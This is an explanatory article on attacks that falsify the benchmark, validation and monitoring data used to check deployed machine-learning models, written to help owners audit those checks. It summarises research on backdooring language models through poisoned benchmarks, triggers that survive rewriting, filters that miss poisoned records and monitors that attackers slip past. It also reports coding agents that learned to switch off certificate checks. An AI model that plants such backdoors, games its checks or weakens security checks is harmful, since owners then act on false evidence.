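# Attacks on the benchmark and validation data of a deployed machine learning system

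## How a deployed model is checked and which data the check uses

A machine learning model derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases, for instance to tell defective machine parts from good ones. The model is deployed once people act on its answers, and the cases it handles from then on are its operational inputs. Because a model that was accurate at release may not stay accurate, its owners test it repeatedly by comparing its answers with answers they believe to be right. They use the result to decide whether to keep or replace the model.

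That comparison needs its own data, called *checking data*: stored test records, recent records that somebody has labelled with the correct answer, the labels themselves, and older data that represent normal conditions. A person who can change the checking data can change the result of the check without touching the model or its operational inputs. A false alarm attack makes a stable model look degraded, so the owners retrain it unnecessarily. A concealment attack makes a degraded model look stable, so it stays in use with its errors.

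### Why accuracy falls after release

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe it using probabilities of the inputs, X, and the correct answer, Y. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a hospital may use a model on younger patients after training it on elderly ones, while the diagnostic logic still holds. Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, as when an outbreak makes a disease common. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. New clinical guidelines, for example, can attach a different label to a patient with the same readings. Similar shifts occur in factories when metal from a new supplier reflects light differently, a worn tool produces more bad parts, or a customer tightens a tolerance so that a scratch that used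 to pass is now a defect.

The amount of accuracy lost this way varies widely. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) covers tests of PatchCore, a defect detector that compares patches of an image with stored patches from good parts. Added noise, blur, shadow and distorted perspective lowered its AUROC from 91.6% to 74.4%. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random defective image above a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. On another set of images, with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle, PatchCore lost only 1.6 points, so the simulated damage is probably a poor guide to how fast accuracy falls on a real production line. Severe drops do occur in real use. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) describes a model for inspecting the print on popsicle sticks that degraded severely during on-site testing. The researchers took their 356 production images from that period, so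 the images can't be used to estimate how common such periods are. Guan and colleagues cite a study of slower decline, in which four models predicted deaths in hospital using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually got worse.

Sometimes the equipment changes while the products stay the same. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists sensor degradation and seasonal changes in light as ordinary causes of drift in a factory. In the pilot described in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026), defect detection was so sensitive to lighting that engineers added lamps, moved them, and fitted an anti-glare lens to the camera. Faults in the data path are harder to see. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) points out that a hidden resize, a colour-space mismatch or a new exposure setting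 can alter what reaches the model while the application code stays the same. Retraining is often the wrong fix for such faults.

Owners do not always learn of a decline from their own tests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure bugs worsened the answers of the company's Claude language models in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users complained, but their complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, and the company's evaluations did not detect the problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to products built around the models lowered quality the next spring, and internal evaluations at first did not reproduce the problems users reported. Neither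 case involved tampering, but both show that a product can be worse for weeks while its test results look clean.

Factories have no users typing complaints, but they can track the share of parts that a model flags. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) advises investigating a sudden change in that share. Drift detectors automate this monitoring by raising an alarm when new data differ from stored data or when errors rise. An alarm based only on inputs is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted between the earlier and later halves, yet the fraud model showed no consistent loss in performance. To know whether a model has become worse, its owners need correct answers to compare with its outputs.

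### The checking loop

The check starts with collecting records. AWS's *Model quality* documents an Amazon monitoring service, now closed to new customers, in which the owner switches on data capture to store the model's live inputs and predictions. Owners can rarely afford to label all of these records, so they label a sample.

The next step is to label the data with the correct answers. A lender gets the label for a loan when the borrower repays or defaults, which may take years. For a machined part, someone has to inspect or measure it. Missing labels are a standing complaint in the field. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, covers this complaint as raised both at the team's workshops and in the literature, where other researchers call such labels late, costly or unobtainable. In the AWS service,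 the labels sit in a storage bucket until a monitoring job merges them with the captured predictions.

A *scorer* then turns predictions and labels into a score. The scorer may be a short program that counts matches, a person, or another model. The problems a check can find depend on what the scorer measures. Guan and colleagues describe models of acute kidney injury that, over nine years, kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the real rates. A hospital that scored only the ranking would have missed this drift.

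The fourth step compares the score with a threshold or an earlier score. Guan and colleagues write the usual rule as

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ

where f is the model, m the measure (accuracy, say), D_t the labelled records from the current period, D_val the validation data that supply the baseline, and δ the drop that the owners will tolerate. The rule has two sides, and data feed both of them. A lower score on D_t can trip it, and so can a higher baseline. The AWS service even derives its thresholds automatically from a baseline dataset, so an error in that dataset carries over into every later comparison.

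Finally, the owners decide whether to keep the model, investigate, retrain it on newer data, or roll back to an earlier version. Rolling back helps when a recent change caused the problem, and Anthropic used it for two of its three bugs in 2025. It does little against drift, since the earlier version is even less suited to the new conditions. The rule that turns a score or an alarm into retraining is called the *retraining trigger*, and it need not involve a person. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* explains how a fall in accuracy below a threshold can start a retraining job, which then trains the new model on the same labels that were used to check the old one. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the expense of retraining against the losses from continued mistakes. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas,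 Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) reports that correcting and revalidating a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months.

### Benchmark set, monitoring sample and reference window

A *benchmark set* is a fixed, labelled set on which the owners score the model before a release and again at intervals. If the model is also fixed and gives the same answer to the same input, its score on an unaltered set stays the same even when the outside world changes. A difference of even one record needs explaining, because it means that the model, the software around it, or the set itself has changed. Language models often vary their answers from run to run, so their scores can vary slightly without any such change. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a set, from generalized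 accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An owner who treats benchmark accuracy as generalized accuracy assumes that the population still resembles the set.

A *monitoring sample* is a set of recent operational records that someone has labeled to measure the model's current accuracy. It reflects changes in real conditions, which the benchmark set cannot do. But each check uses a new sample, so the score varies by chance, and more people or systems handle the data between the camera and the scorer.

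A monitor compares new data with a *reference window*, a set of stored data that represents normal conditions. This often requires no labels because the monitor compares distributions, such as the spread of brightness values last month and this week. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a monitor that runs on January 31 uses the last seven days as current data and the period from January 1 to January 24 as the reference. The window can be fixed or rolling. A rolling window adjusts to seasonal changes, but very slow drift also enters the reference, so each month looks much like the one before. *How to choose a reference dataset in ML monitoring*, part of a course by the monitoring software maker Evidently AI, recommends held-out validation data or earlier production batches as the reference. Training data are a poor substitute, partly because developers have usually cleaned them.

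Validation data are used before release to check whether the model is good enough to use, and monitoring data are used afterwards to check whether it still is. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats monitoring as an extension of testing, needed because no test can cover every situation in advance. In the assembly-line pilot, for example, the hood-detection and tracking module came close to 100% accuracy on its validation set after the engineers had fixed the lighting. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* credits this to carefully chosen images and a stable camera position. If the camera were later bumped out of position, the validation score would still be nearly 100%.

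### Right and wrong verdicts

Whatever data the owners use, the check can come out in four ways.

| | The check reports "stable" | The check reports "degraded" |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is stable** | Correct: the owners keep it. | Wrong: they investigate or retrain for nothing. This is the aim of a false alarm attack. |
| **The model has degraded** | Wrong: it stays in use and its errors go on. This is the aim of a concealment attack. | Correct: they retrain it, repair the data path or roll back. |

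Both wrong verdicts also occur without an attacker, through bad luck, careless labelling or a badly placed threshold. An owner who suspects tampering needs to know how often this happens, and a worked example makes that easier to judge.

Suppose a camera photographs the parts leaving a machine and a classifier calls each one good or defective. At every check, the factory scores the classifier on 2,000 labelled records. At release it got 1,880 of them right, or 94%. Retraining starts when accuracy is below 92%, which means 1,839 or fewer correct. In one scenario, the classifier is still at 94%. In the other, drift has lowered its accuracy to 89%, or 1,780 correct, so it should be retrained. The records include plenty of defective parts because, if only one part in twenty were defective, a classifier that called every part good would score 95% without catching any defects.

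When the 2,000 records are a fresh monitoring sample, a stable classifier will not get exactly 1,880 right every time. NIST gives the standard error of a simple average as the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. For answers that are either right or wrong, with accuracy p, that is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.94 × 0.06/2,000) ≈ 0.0053

or about 0.5 percentage points, between ten and eleven records. In roughly 19 checks out of 20, an honest score will fall between 93% and 95%. A result of 93.2% after last month's 94.1% is no sign of drift, and no sign of tampering either.

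The threshold of 92% lies nearly four standard errors below 94%, so chance alone would push the stable classifier under it only about once in 10,000 checks. A classifier with 89% accuracy would pass by chance even less often, although its standard error is a little larger, at 0.7 points. A wrong verdict in this factory is therefore better explained by faulty labels, an unrepresentative sample or tampering than by chance.

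With a smaller sample of 200 records, the standard error at 94% is 1.7 points, and a stable classifier would fall below 92% in about one check in ten. Dasari's simulations ran into this problem. On the synthetic data, one trigger started retraining when the error over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, against a normal error of 23.8%. By the same formula, the standard error there is 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. Across the runs in which the model stayed frozen between retrainings, triggers of this type used 66 to 77% of their retraining budget before any drift had begun. A stricter rule, which required a statistically clear jump in errors, retrained too rarely. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget, and accuracy after the drift averaged 55%, against 71% for retraining on a schedule.

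The formula also assumes that the records are independent. Parts from one batch of metal tend to share their faults, so the score on a sample with 400 parts from a single odd batch can differ from 94% by much more than half a point. The factory can measure this variation directly from how much its scores changed between checks during a period when it had good reason to think nothing was wrong.

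## How attacks on checking data differ from attacks on operational inputs

An attacker can interfere with a machine learning system through its training data, its operational inputs or its checking data. Any of these attacks can lower a score, but the right response differs for each.

An attack on operational inputs causes errors directly, whereas an attack on checking data does harm by misleading the owners into a bad decision. Suppose the factory's classifier, which normally gets 94% of records right, scores 89% at the next check. Somebody may have been smearing a film on the parts before they reach the camera, in which case the classifier really is making more mistakes and letting defective parts through. Or somebody may have changed labels in the file of test records. In that case the classifier still sorts parts as well as it did last month, and nothing goes wrong on the line until the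 owners act on the false score.

### Three places of attack

In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or alters training records so that the model learns something wrong. Poisoning can lower accuracy overall, or it can install a *backdoor*, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain feature, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in network intrusion detection models by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, and the models still worked almost normally on clean traffic. The attacker may not need a login either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers attackers who plant text on public web pages that developers later collect, and takes a rough threshold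 of about 250 poisoned pages from earlier work. If one planted page in ten survived the developers' filtering, the attacker would have to plant about 2,500 to reach that threshold.

In *evasion*, the attacker does not change the model but alters an operational input so that the model gives a wrong output. Anyone who can submit an input, or touch an object in view of the system's camera, can try this.

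Standard lists of attacks have no separate category for checking data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, lists six things an attacker may control: training data, their labels, the model, its source code, queries to the model, and "testing data". Here "testing data" means inputs that the attacker alters once the model is in use, so a company that copied the term into its security rules could protect its live inputs and overlook its stored test set.

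| | Training data | Operational inputs | Checking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in the model** | It learns a wrong pattern. | None. | None, unless the owners retrain or replace it. |
| **Change in real decisions** | Errors on many inputs, or only on those with the trigger. | Errors on the altered inputs. | None at first. Later changes follow from the owners' decision. |
| **What the owners see** | A lower score after crude poisoning, often a normal one after a backdoor. | A true fall in accuracy, if they label the altered inputs correctly. | A score that does not match the model's real accuracy. |
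| **When harm begins** | When the poisoned model meets an input that it now gets wrong. | With the first altered input that fools the model. | When the owners act on the score, or fail to act because of it. |
| **How long harm lasts** | Until the owners clean the data and replace the model. | Until the attacker stops or the owners adapt the model. | Until the owners find the tampering or correct the decision that it caused. |
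| **Access the attacker needs** | A way to get records into the training set. | A way to submit or physically alter inputs. | A way to alter stored records, labels or the reference window, or to influence what goes into them. |

A concealment attack cannot create errors on its own, so the attacker has to wait for drift to degrade the model or degrade it some other way. The attack then does harm by prolonging the errors. If a check on unaltered data would have exposed the decline in March and the owners discover it in June, the attack has added three months of errors. A false alarm attack works at any time on a model that is performing well, and the harm depends on how the owners respond. If they inspect the data first and find the altered labels, they lose a day or two. If they retrain automatically, they pay for the retraining and may get a worse model.

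An attacker who wants to change the model itself may be unable to do so through checking data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control training data, benchmark test data or both. It leaves out cases in which developers used the attacker's data only for evaluation, because the poisoned data would not then change the model. That limit is sensible for research on backdoors, but it excludes attacks meant to mislead the owners about a model that stays the same.

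Some systems learn from their own test results. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested three coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software and that revise their own instructions or tools after each round of scoring. The poisoned benchmark tasks required code to fetch data from a web server. Every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so code could pass only if it switched off the certificate check. One agent, Hyperagents, rewrote its internal instructions in a way that often led it to switch off the check in later, ordinary tasks too. Contamination often persisted after further rounds on clean benchmarks. The attack is not reliable, since it worked on another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, only after the researchers had rewritten one of its internal prompts. Even so, a benchmark that a system uses to improve itself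 is also training data, and the system's owners should protect it as such.

### How the same small change serves opposite ends

An *adversarial example* is an input that the model would have classified correctly, with a small alteration that makes it answer wrongly. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, set its definition beside that of its mirror image, the hypocritical example, which is an input that the model gets wrong, slightly altered so that the model gets it right. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and x′ the altered input. Then

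adversarial: f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y

hypocritical: f(x) ≠ y, but f(x′) = y

and in both cases ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The last condition limits the size of the change. In the team's main experiments ε was 8/255, which means that no colour value in a pixel could move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. People hardly notice such a change, and the correct label stays the same.

The search for a suitable change is also nearly the same. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives little weight to the correct label. To produce an error, the attacker nudges the pixels to raise the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. The same steps produce a correct answer if the attacker nudges the pixels to lower the loss.

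Good models have little natural resistance to adversarial changes. Tao and colleagues tested a WideResNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.4% of the ordinary photographs correctly and none of the adversarial ones. The accuracy of a VGG-16, an older type, fell from 92.9% to zero. These figures show the worst case for changes of this size, because the attackers knew the model in full and could set every pixel. Someone smearing film on metal parts cannot control the image that precisely.

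The effect of an altered image depends on where the attacker puts it. An adversarial example causes a real mistake in live traffic, but in a stored test set it lowers the score without causing a mistake in use. A hypocritical example, which is altered so that the model gets it right, is harmless in live traffic, but a test set full of them can hide most of a bad model's errors. The harm comes later, when someone trusts the score and uses the model on ordinary inputs, even if the attacker is no longer present.

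If poisoning ruins a model's general accuracy, the owners will normally notice when they test the model. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide the damage by altering the test data as well.

### Adversarial drift

Evasion that goes on long enough looks like drift. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this *adversarial drift*. Only the malicious records change, and how they change depends on the model in use, because the attacker studies it before trying to defeat it.

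The researchers simulated the process on streams of 20,000 records, half of them legitimate and half malicious. After the first 1,000 records, the attacker mixed a few probes into the usual malicious traffic and noted which ones the classifier accepted as legitimate. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed during this stage. From record 10,000, the attacker combined successful probes into new inputs and sent those.

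On four datasets, which included phishing pages and the mouse movements of bots, a classifier that was never updated averaged 69 to 74% accuracy over the whole stream. A classifier that immediately received the correct label for every record, and could retrain when its accuracy fell, averaged 94 to 98%. Since the attack occupied only the second half of each stream, the first classifier was probably right about half the time during the attack, which is roughly what it would score if it accepted every malicious record and still recognised the legitimate ones.

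An alarm during such an attack is correct, and retraining is a reasonable response. In longer simulations with five rounds of attack, the classifier with full labels averaged 95 to 98%, compared with 51 to 55% for the one without updates. But the attacker can probe each new model, so the owners have to keep paying for labels and retraining. The researchers acknowledge that few owners could label every record immediately.

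Without labels, the owners may get no alarm at all. Sethi and Kantardzic also tried a detector that counts how many unlabelled records fall in the region where the classifier has low confidence. It missed the attack on all four datasets, because the simulated attacker had discarded the probes that looked uncertain. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) describes other streams with drift that common detectors miss. To the owners, such a failure looks much like a concealment attack, because the monitor raises no alarm while the model gets worse. But here nobody has altered the stored data, so an audit of the files would find nothing wrong. A random sample of recent records with correct labels would reveal the fall in accuracy.

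### Attacks that an honest benchmark misses

Intact checking data do not guarantee a sound model. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a study of training integrity, consider an owner who pays an outside company to train a model. At each step, training adjusts the model according to a gradient, G, which shows how each of the model's internal numbers affects its error. A dishonest company can replace the normal gradient with

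G_adv = G_normal + λG_target

where G_target steers the model towards a chosen wrong answer on a chosen input and λ sets the strength of the push.

The researchers compared honest and attacked training runs of 10,000 steps for an image classifier, ResNet-152, and a language model, Qwen3-4B. The attacker picked ten targets and interfered in 100 steps for each. All ten manipulations worked on both models, but benchmark scores barely changed. Top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first choice is correct, fell from 93.14% to 93.06% for the image classifier and rose by 0.024 points for the language model.

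A change of 0.08 points is far too small to stand out in the factory's fresh samples of 2,000 records, where the standard error was about half a point. Even if all ten targets had been among those records, the score would have dropped by only half a point. The owners could not have relied on an exact match with an earlier score either, because the attack came with a newly trained model. The result may not extend to every target. In their other tests of this manipulation, Su and colleagues chose inputs on which the model's first and second choices were almost tied, and overturning a confident answer might change the score more.

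Poisoning training data can even raise a model's score on an unaltered benchmark. Wu and colleagues trained small language models on poisoned data and tested them on unaltered benchmarks. Scores rose by 2.28 to 37.26 points, while the backdoor worked on 91.67% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. One model improved from 56% to 74% at judging the sentiment of tweets, but also learned to label almost every text about AI as negative. The team ran each configuration only once, so the exact gains could differ, but an owner choosing training data by benchmark score would still have had good reason to pick the poisoned set.

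False confidence can also come from a developer who knows the test in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a dishonest developer knows some of the records that an auditor will use, puts copies of them in the training set, and adds other records with malicious labels. On six datasets, the resulting models were accurate on the audit data but performed poorly on data representing real use. Testing on new records that the developer had never seen would have helped the auditor, but comparing the audit records with a saved copy would not, because nobody had changed them.

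Drift alarms are not much use for finding poisoned training records. *Online AutoML* (2026) examined models that kept learning from new data in networks of connected devices. No drift alarm coincided with a poisoned record when the attacker flipped labels, and only a few did when the attacker added noise. In one noise test with 40% poisoning, one of the undefended model's 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned record. Counting only alarms that coincide with a poisoned record is a strict test, since such a record can also cause errors some time after it arrives. Still, the results mean that owners cannot rely on inspecting the record that set off the alarm.

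### When a live record is also checking data

Because a monitoring sample comes from live traffic, one altered record can cause a wrong decision today and affect the model's score next week.

The most important factor here is when the attacker altered the data. If the attacker altered the input before the model answered, the model made a real decision on the altered version. As long as the label is correct, a wrong answer in the record is a real error, and an alarm based on such errors is correct. If the attacker altered the stored record or its label afterwards, the model had already acted on the original input, so the change affects only the check, as it would in a benchmark set.

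Correct labels matter just as much when records go on to retraining. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tested attacks that slip disguised malicious programs into a feed that a malware classifier learns from. When these programs were labeled "benign", the classifier caught fewer malicious programs, only 86% in the worst case, with a poisoning rate of 2.85%. When the labels were correct, its performance stayed stable.

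Even a score computed from correct labels can mislead the owners about the cases they care about. Suppose a website classifies images for its customers, and a competitor uploads thousands of difficult images that no customer would send. The model gets them wrong, so accuracy on that week's traffic falls and sets off an alarm. The owners might conclude that the service has become worse, although customers get the same answers as before. This attack would be harder in a factory, because the attacker would have to put extra parts on the line.

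An attacker can cause the opposite mistake by keeping altered records out of the sample. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier with a drift detector that sends the 500 most unusual files, out of about 6,200 in one dataset, to a human analyst. To succeed, a malicious file has to fool the classifier and look ordinary enough to avoid being sent to the analyst. If the owners estimated accuracy from those 500 files, they would miss the errors the attacker had hidden. A random sample is safer in this respect because its selection does not depend on what a file looks like.

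The attack is harder because an altered file must both fool the classifier and get past the detector. Larger alterations fooled the classifier more often, and in one dataset the largest did so every time. But as the alterations grew, CADE, one of the two detectors, began to flag the files as unfamiliar, and the share that passed both tests could fall.

Falsified live records can also corrupt the history that a monitor uses for comparison. In *ConfGuard* (2026), the attacker falsifies engine sensor readings that a model uses to predict how long each engine will last. The monitor compares new predictions with past ones, but an attacker who has been present since the engine began to wear has influenced both. In a false alarm here, the model itself is wrong because it predicts that a healthy engine is close to failure. The monitor cut the success rate of one fixed attack that causes false alarms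 from 100% to 14%, but an attacker who kept every step within the range the monitor would accept still succeeded in 64% of healthy periods. Hiding real wear worked in only 22% of cases, with or without a monitor, because altered readings could raise the predicted life by a median of only 9 cycles but lower it by 67.

If the owners also retrain on the monitoring sample, tampering with it also changes the model, and correct labels do not fully prevent this. In a study by Yang and colleagues, the attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which entered the training set correctly labelled "benign". In one dataset, adding 100 such files to a training set of about 22,000 let 87 to 100% of malicious files with the trigger pass the retrained classifier. An ordinary accuracy score could stay normal after such an attack, because the model would still classify files without the trigger correctly.

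## Listing the checking data and who can change them

To judge whether a score might be false, a person needs to know which files, settings and programs went into it and who can change them. Often no single person knows all of this. tianpan.co's *The Eval-Set Poison Pill*, a practitioner's essay, describes a common division of work in which the data team runs the labelling, the machine learning team runs the scoring, and the product team decides whether the result is good enough for release. None of the three is responsible for auditing the test set. An inventory gives whoever takes on the audit a place to start.

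### Tracing a decision back to its data

The owners start by listing every decision to keep, retrain or release a model, including those that software makes without a person. For each decision, they write out the rule and trace each quantity in it to the file, person or program that produced it. They then trace each file in the same way, until they reach something outside their own records, such as a camera, a person who assigned a label, or an organisation that published a dataset. A search that starts from folders will find the test set, but it can easily miss a threshold in a configuration file or last year's score in somebody's spreadsheet.

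A list of the usual components helps to find gaps. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen, drawing on the platforms that Uber and Google use. Several affect a check without looking like test data, such as the step that splits data into training, validation and test sets, and the *feature store*, a database of processed inputs that training, experiments and live predictions all share.

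Next to each item, the owners record who can write to it. They should get these names from the actual permissions, because the written policy may be out of date. The list includes administrators, accounts that programs run under, contractors whose accounts are still open, and anyone who can change the item before it reaches the company. In its risk analysis of machine learning systems, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2020) asks of stored data: "Who has access to the data pool, and why?" The owners can usually remove access at once from anyone who has no reason for it.

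The owners can test the finished list by trying to recompute an old verdict from the listed items alone. If they need another file, the list is incomplete.

For the factory with the parts classifier, the inventory could look like this (the staff and suppliers are invented):

| Item | What it does in the check | Who can write to it | Do they see the model's predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark images and labels | Determine the score before each release | Two quality engineers, the file server's administrator | Engineers only |
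| Stored camera images | Show the labellers what the part looked like | The camera supplier through remote updates, the database administrator | Administrator only |
| Stored predictions | Supply the answers to be scored | The logging program, the database administrator | Yes |
| Sampling script | Picks 2,000 recent records | One data engineer | Yes |
| Labels of the monitoring sample | Supply the answers taken as correct | An outside labelling firm, an inspector who settles disputes | Inspector only |
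| Reference window | Represents normal conditions for the drift detector | The data engineer, a nightly copying job | Engineer only |
| Score at release, 94% | Serves as the baseline | Nine people who can edit the results spreadsheet | Yes |
| Threshold, 92% | Separates "stable" from "degraded" | Three machine learning engineers | Yes |
| Scorer | Counts the correct answers | The same three engineers, the publishers of the software packages it uses | Engineers only |
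| Retraining trigger | Starts the retraining job | The same three engineers, the cloud administrator | Engineers only |

The release score, stored in a spreadsheet, is the least protected item here. If the factory set its threshold two points below that score, anyone with access to the spreadsheet could raise the threshold from 92% to 95% by changing the score from 94% to 97%. A classifier that still scored about 94% would then fail almost every check, even though all the images and labels were genuine.

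The sampling script is small but also deserves attention. BIML warns that an attacker who can influence how data are split between training and evaluation gains great power over the system, and that a random split is at risk if the attacker controls the source of randomness. In the factory, someone who could predict which 2,000 records the script would pick would know in advance which ones to alter.

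People who appear in several rows can make their changes consistent with each other. If the database administrator altered only the stored predictions, the owners could detect the change by rerunning the classifier on the stored images and comparing the results. If the administrator also replaced the images to match the altered predictions, the results would agree.

### Who has access, and why they might misuse it

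Outsourced labellers change checking data as part of their job, and those who do it badly are usually motivated by pay. As tianpan.co points out, a labeller who earns more for speed, and whose customer inspects only a sample, does best by carefully labelling the records likely to be inspected and rushing the rest. A malicious labeller could mislabel a group of records that nobody is likely to inspect. The labelling firm also earns more when the model looks degraded, if it charges per label and each retraining needs thousands of new ones. If its earlier labels trained the model, the firm may prefer that nobody discovers their faults.

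Contributors to a shared test set can use it to protect a version they like. In tianpan.co's example, a contributor writes test items that the current prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model) handles well but any changed prompt would fail. The next version then looks worse, and this false alarm leads the team to go back to the old one.

People who have no account with the company can affect a test set that uses images from the internet. A factory with few examples of a rare crack might add public photographs of cracks. If it stores only the web addresses, the owner of a site can replace a photograph after the factory has approved it. Most people who could do this have no reason to care about one factory's classifier, so the risk matters more for test sets that many companies use. Honest changes at the source can also do damage. BIML gives the example of a data source,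 public or internal, whose owner recodes it so that the same field means something else.

Insiders usually have the clearest motives. An engineer whose bonus depends on the model's accuracy gains from a high score, as does a supplier whose contract is up for renewal, while a colleague who wants to replace the model gains from a low one. Insiders can also distort a test set without meaning to. According to tianpan.co, the most common case is an employee with strong views on, say, how polite an answer should be, who labels thousands of records accordingly. If nobody else labels the same records, that employee's preferences become the standard.

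Intruders have to break in first. Bitton and colleagues modelled a company network in which an attacker takes over a public web server through a known type of flaw, uses its permitted connection to the internal feature store, and changes the stored data through a second flaw. They assigned a probability of 0.71 to the first step, 0.61 to the second, and 0.35 to the success of the poisoning attack that follows. With an impact of 0.66, the risk is

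0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

compared with 0.20 for an attacker who simply sends misleading inputs to the model. These numbers come from general severity categories, so they are useful only for ranking. The ranking might change for checking data in the same store. An intruder who wants to falsify a score doesn't have to make poisoned records work through a training process, which is the least likely of the three steps. Changing the labels is enough.

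### Publishers of benchmarks

A company that uses an outside benchmark lets the publisher choose the questions, the correct answers and often the scorer. The company's copy may come from someone other than the original publisher. Roesner and Kohno consider an attacker who quietly alters a well-known benchmark and distributes the changed copy, and another who releases a new benchmark.

Some publishers keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Users cannot inspect the questions either, so they depend more on the publisher's honesty and care. Wu and colleagues describe FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until after OpenAI had announced its own score. A later internal review found errors in some of the questions. These facts are not evidence of tampering, but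 outsiders could not have discovered either of them from the score.

A publisher can also affect the model itself, because developers want high scores and choose training data that help them get there. Many benchmarks come with an official training set. Other organisations sell or give away data meant to improve the score, and some developers train on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. Wu and colleagues designed their BenchDoor attack around this incentive. Besides planting a backdoor, the attacker's data must raise the score on the published test set, B:

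Score(trained model, B) − Score(original model, B) > 0

An attacker who controls the training data, either alone or together with the test data, can influence the model directly. An attacker who controls only the test data depends on those data getting into training, which can happen in three ways. The developer may train on the test questions directly, train on versions rewritten by a language model, or train only on the rewrites that don't resemble the originals too closely. The team tested all five scenarios on three tasks (multiple-choice questions, the sentiment of tweets, and requests that sound dangerous but are harmless) with two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, for 30 combinations. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the source records, depending on the task.

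The score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82.33% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger. For Qwen on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the figures were:

| What the attacker controls | What the developer trains on | Score before and after | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training data | 61.32% → 63.60% | 95.80% |
| Test data | The test questions | 58.70% → 98.98% | 89.40% |
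| Test data | Rewritten test questions | 58.52% → 93.90% | 99.40% |
| Test data | Rewritten questions, close matches removed | 58.52% → 93.36% | 99.40% |
| Both | The training data | 62.76% → 99.18% | 99.20% |

The trigger was a change in formatting. The model learned to pick the first option, whatever the question, when the answer options had labels like "(A)" instead of "A."

The last row is the most worrying for someone who runs checks, because the developer followed good practice and kept the training and test data separate. Wu and colleagues worded the instruction above each question in four equivalent ways and used each wording for one position of the correct answer. Both the ordinary training questions and the test set followed this pattern, so the model could learn to find the answer from the wording of the instruction, and its score of 99.18% is almost no evidence of its knowledge.

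Rewriting removed rare-word triggers in every condition tested and almost always removed invisible characters. But triggers based on the formatting of the options always survived, and a trigger based on the topic of artificial intelligence survived in at least 99.58% of records, presumably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. When few records are poisoned, an attacker who controls only the test data succeeds less often than one who controls the training data. On the tweets, poisoning 100 training records, or 1%, gave Qwen a backdoor that worked at least 99% of the time when the attacker controlled the training data. In the three scenarios where the attacker controlled only the test data, the backdoor worked less than 8% of the time even when 2% of records were poisoned, but 100% of the time when 10% were.

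Two existing filters were of little use. One flags text that a language model finds improbable. With false alarms limited to 5% of clean records, it caught 2.80% of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the poisoned records in the other two tasks. The other flags records on which the trained model still has a high loss, but the poisoned records had a lower loss than the clean ones. Both filters tended to rank poisoned records as less suspicious than clean ones, the second almost always. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that flagging unusually low values might work better. An attacker who expected that filter could try to make the poisoned records look more average, which the team did not test.

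The experiments cover only language tasks, and they don't show that real developers would adopt the data. The attack was also much weaker when developers used *preference optimization*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The backdoor worked at most 30% of the time in that case.

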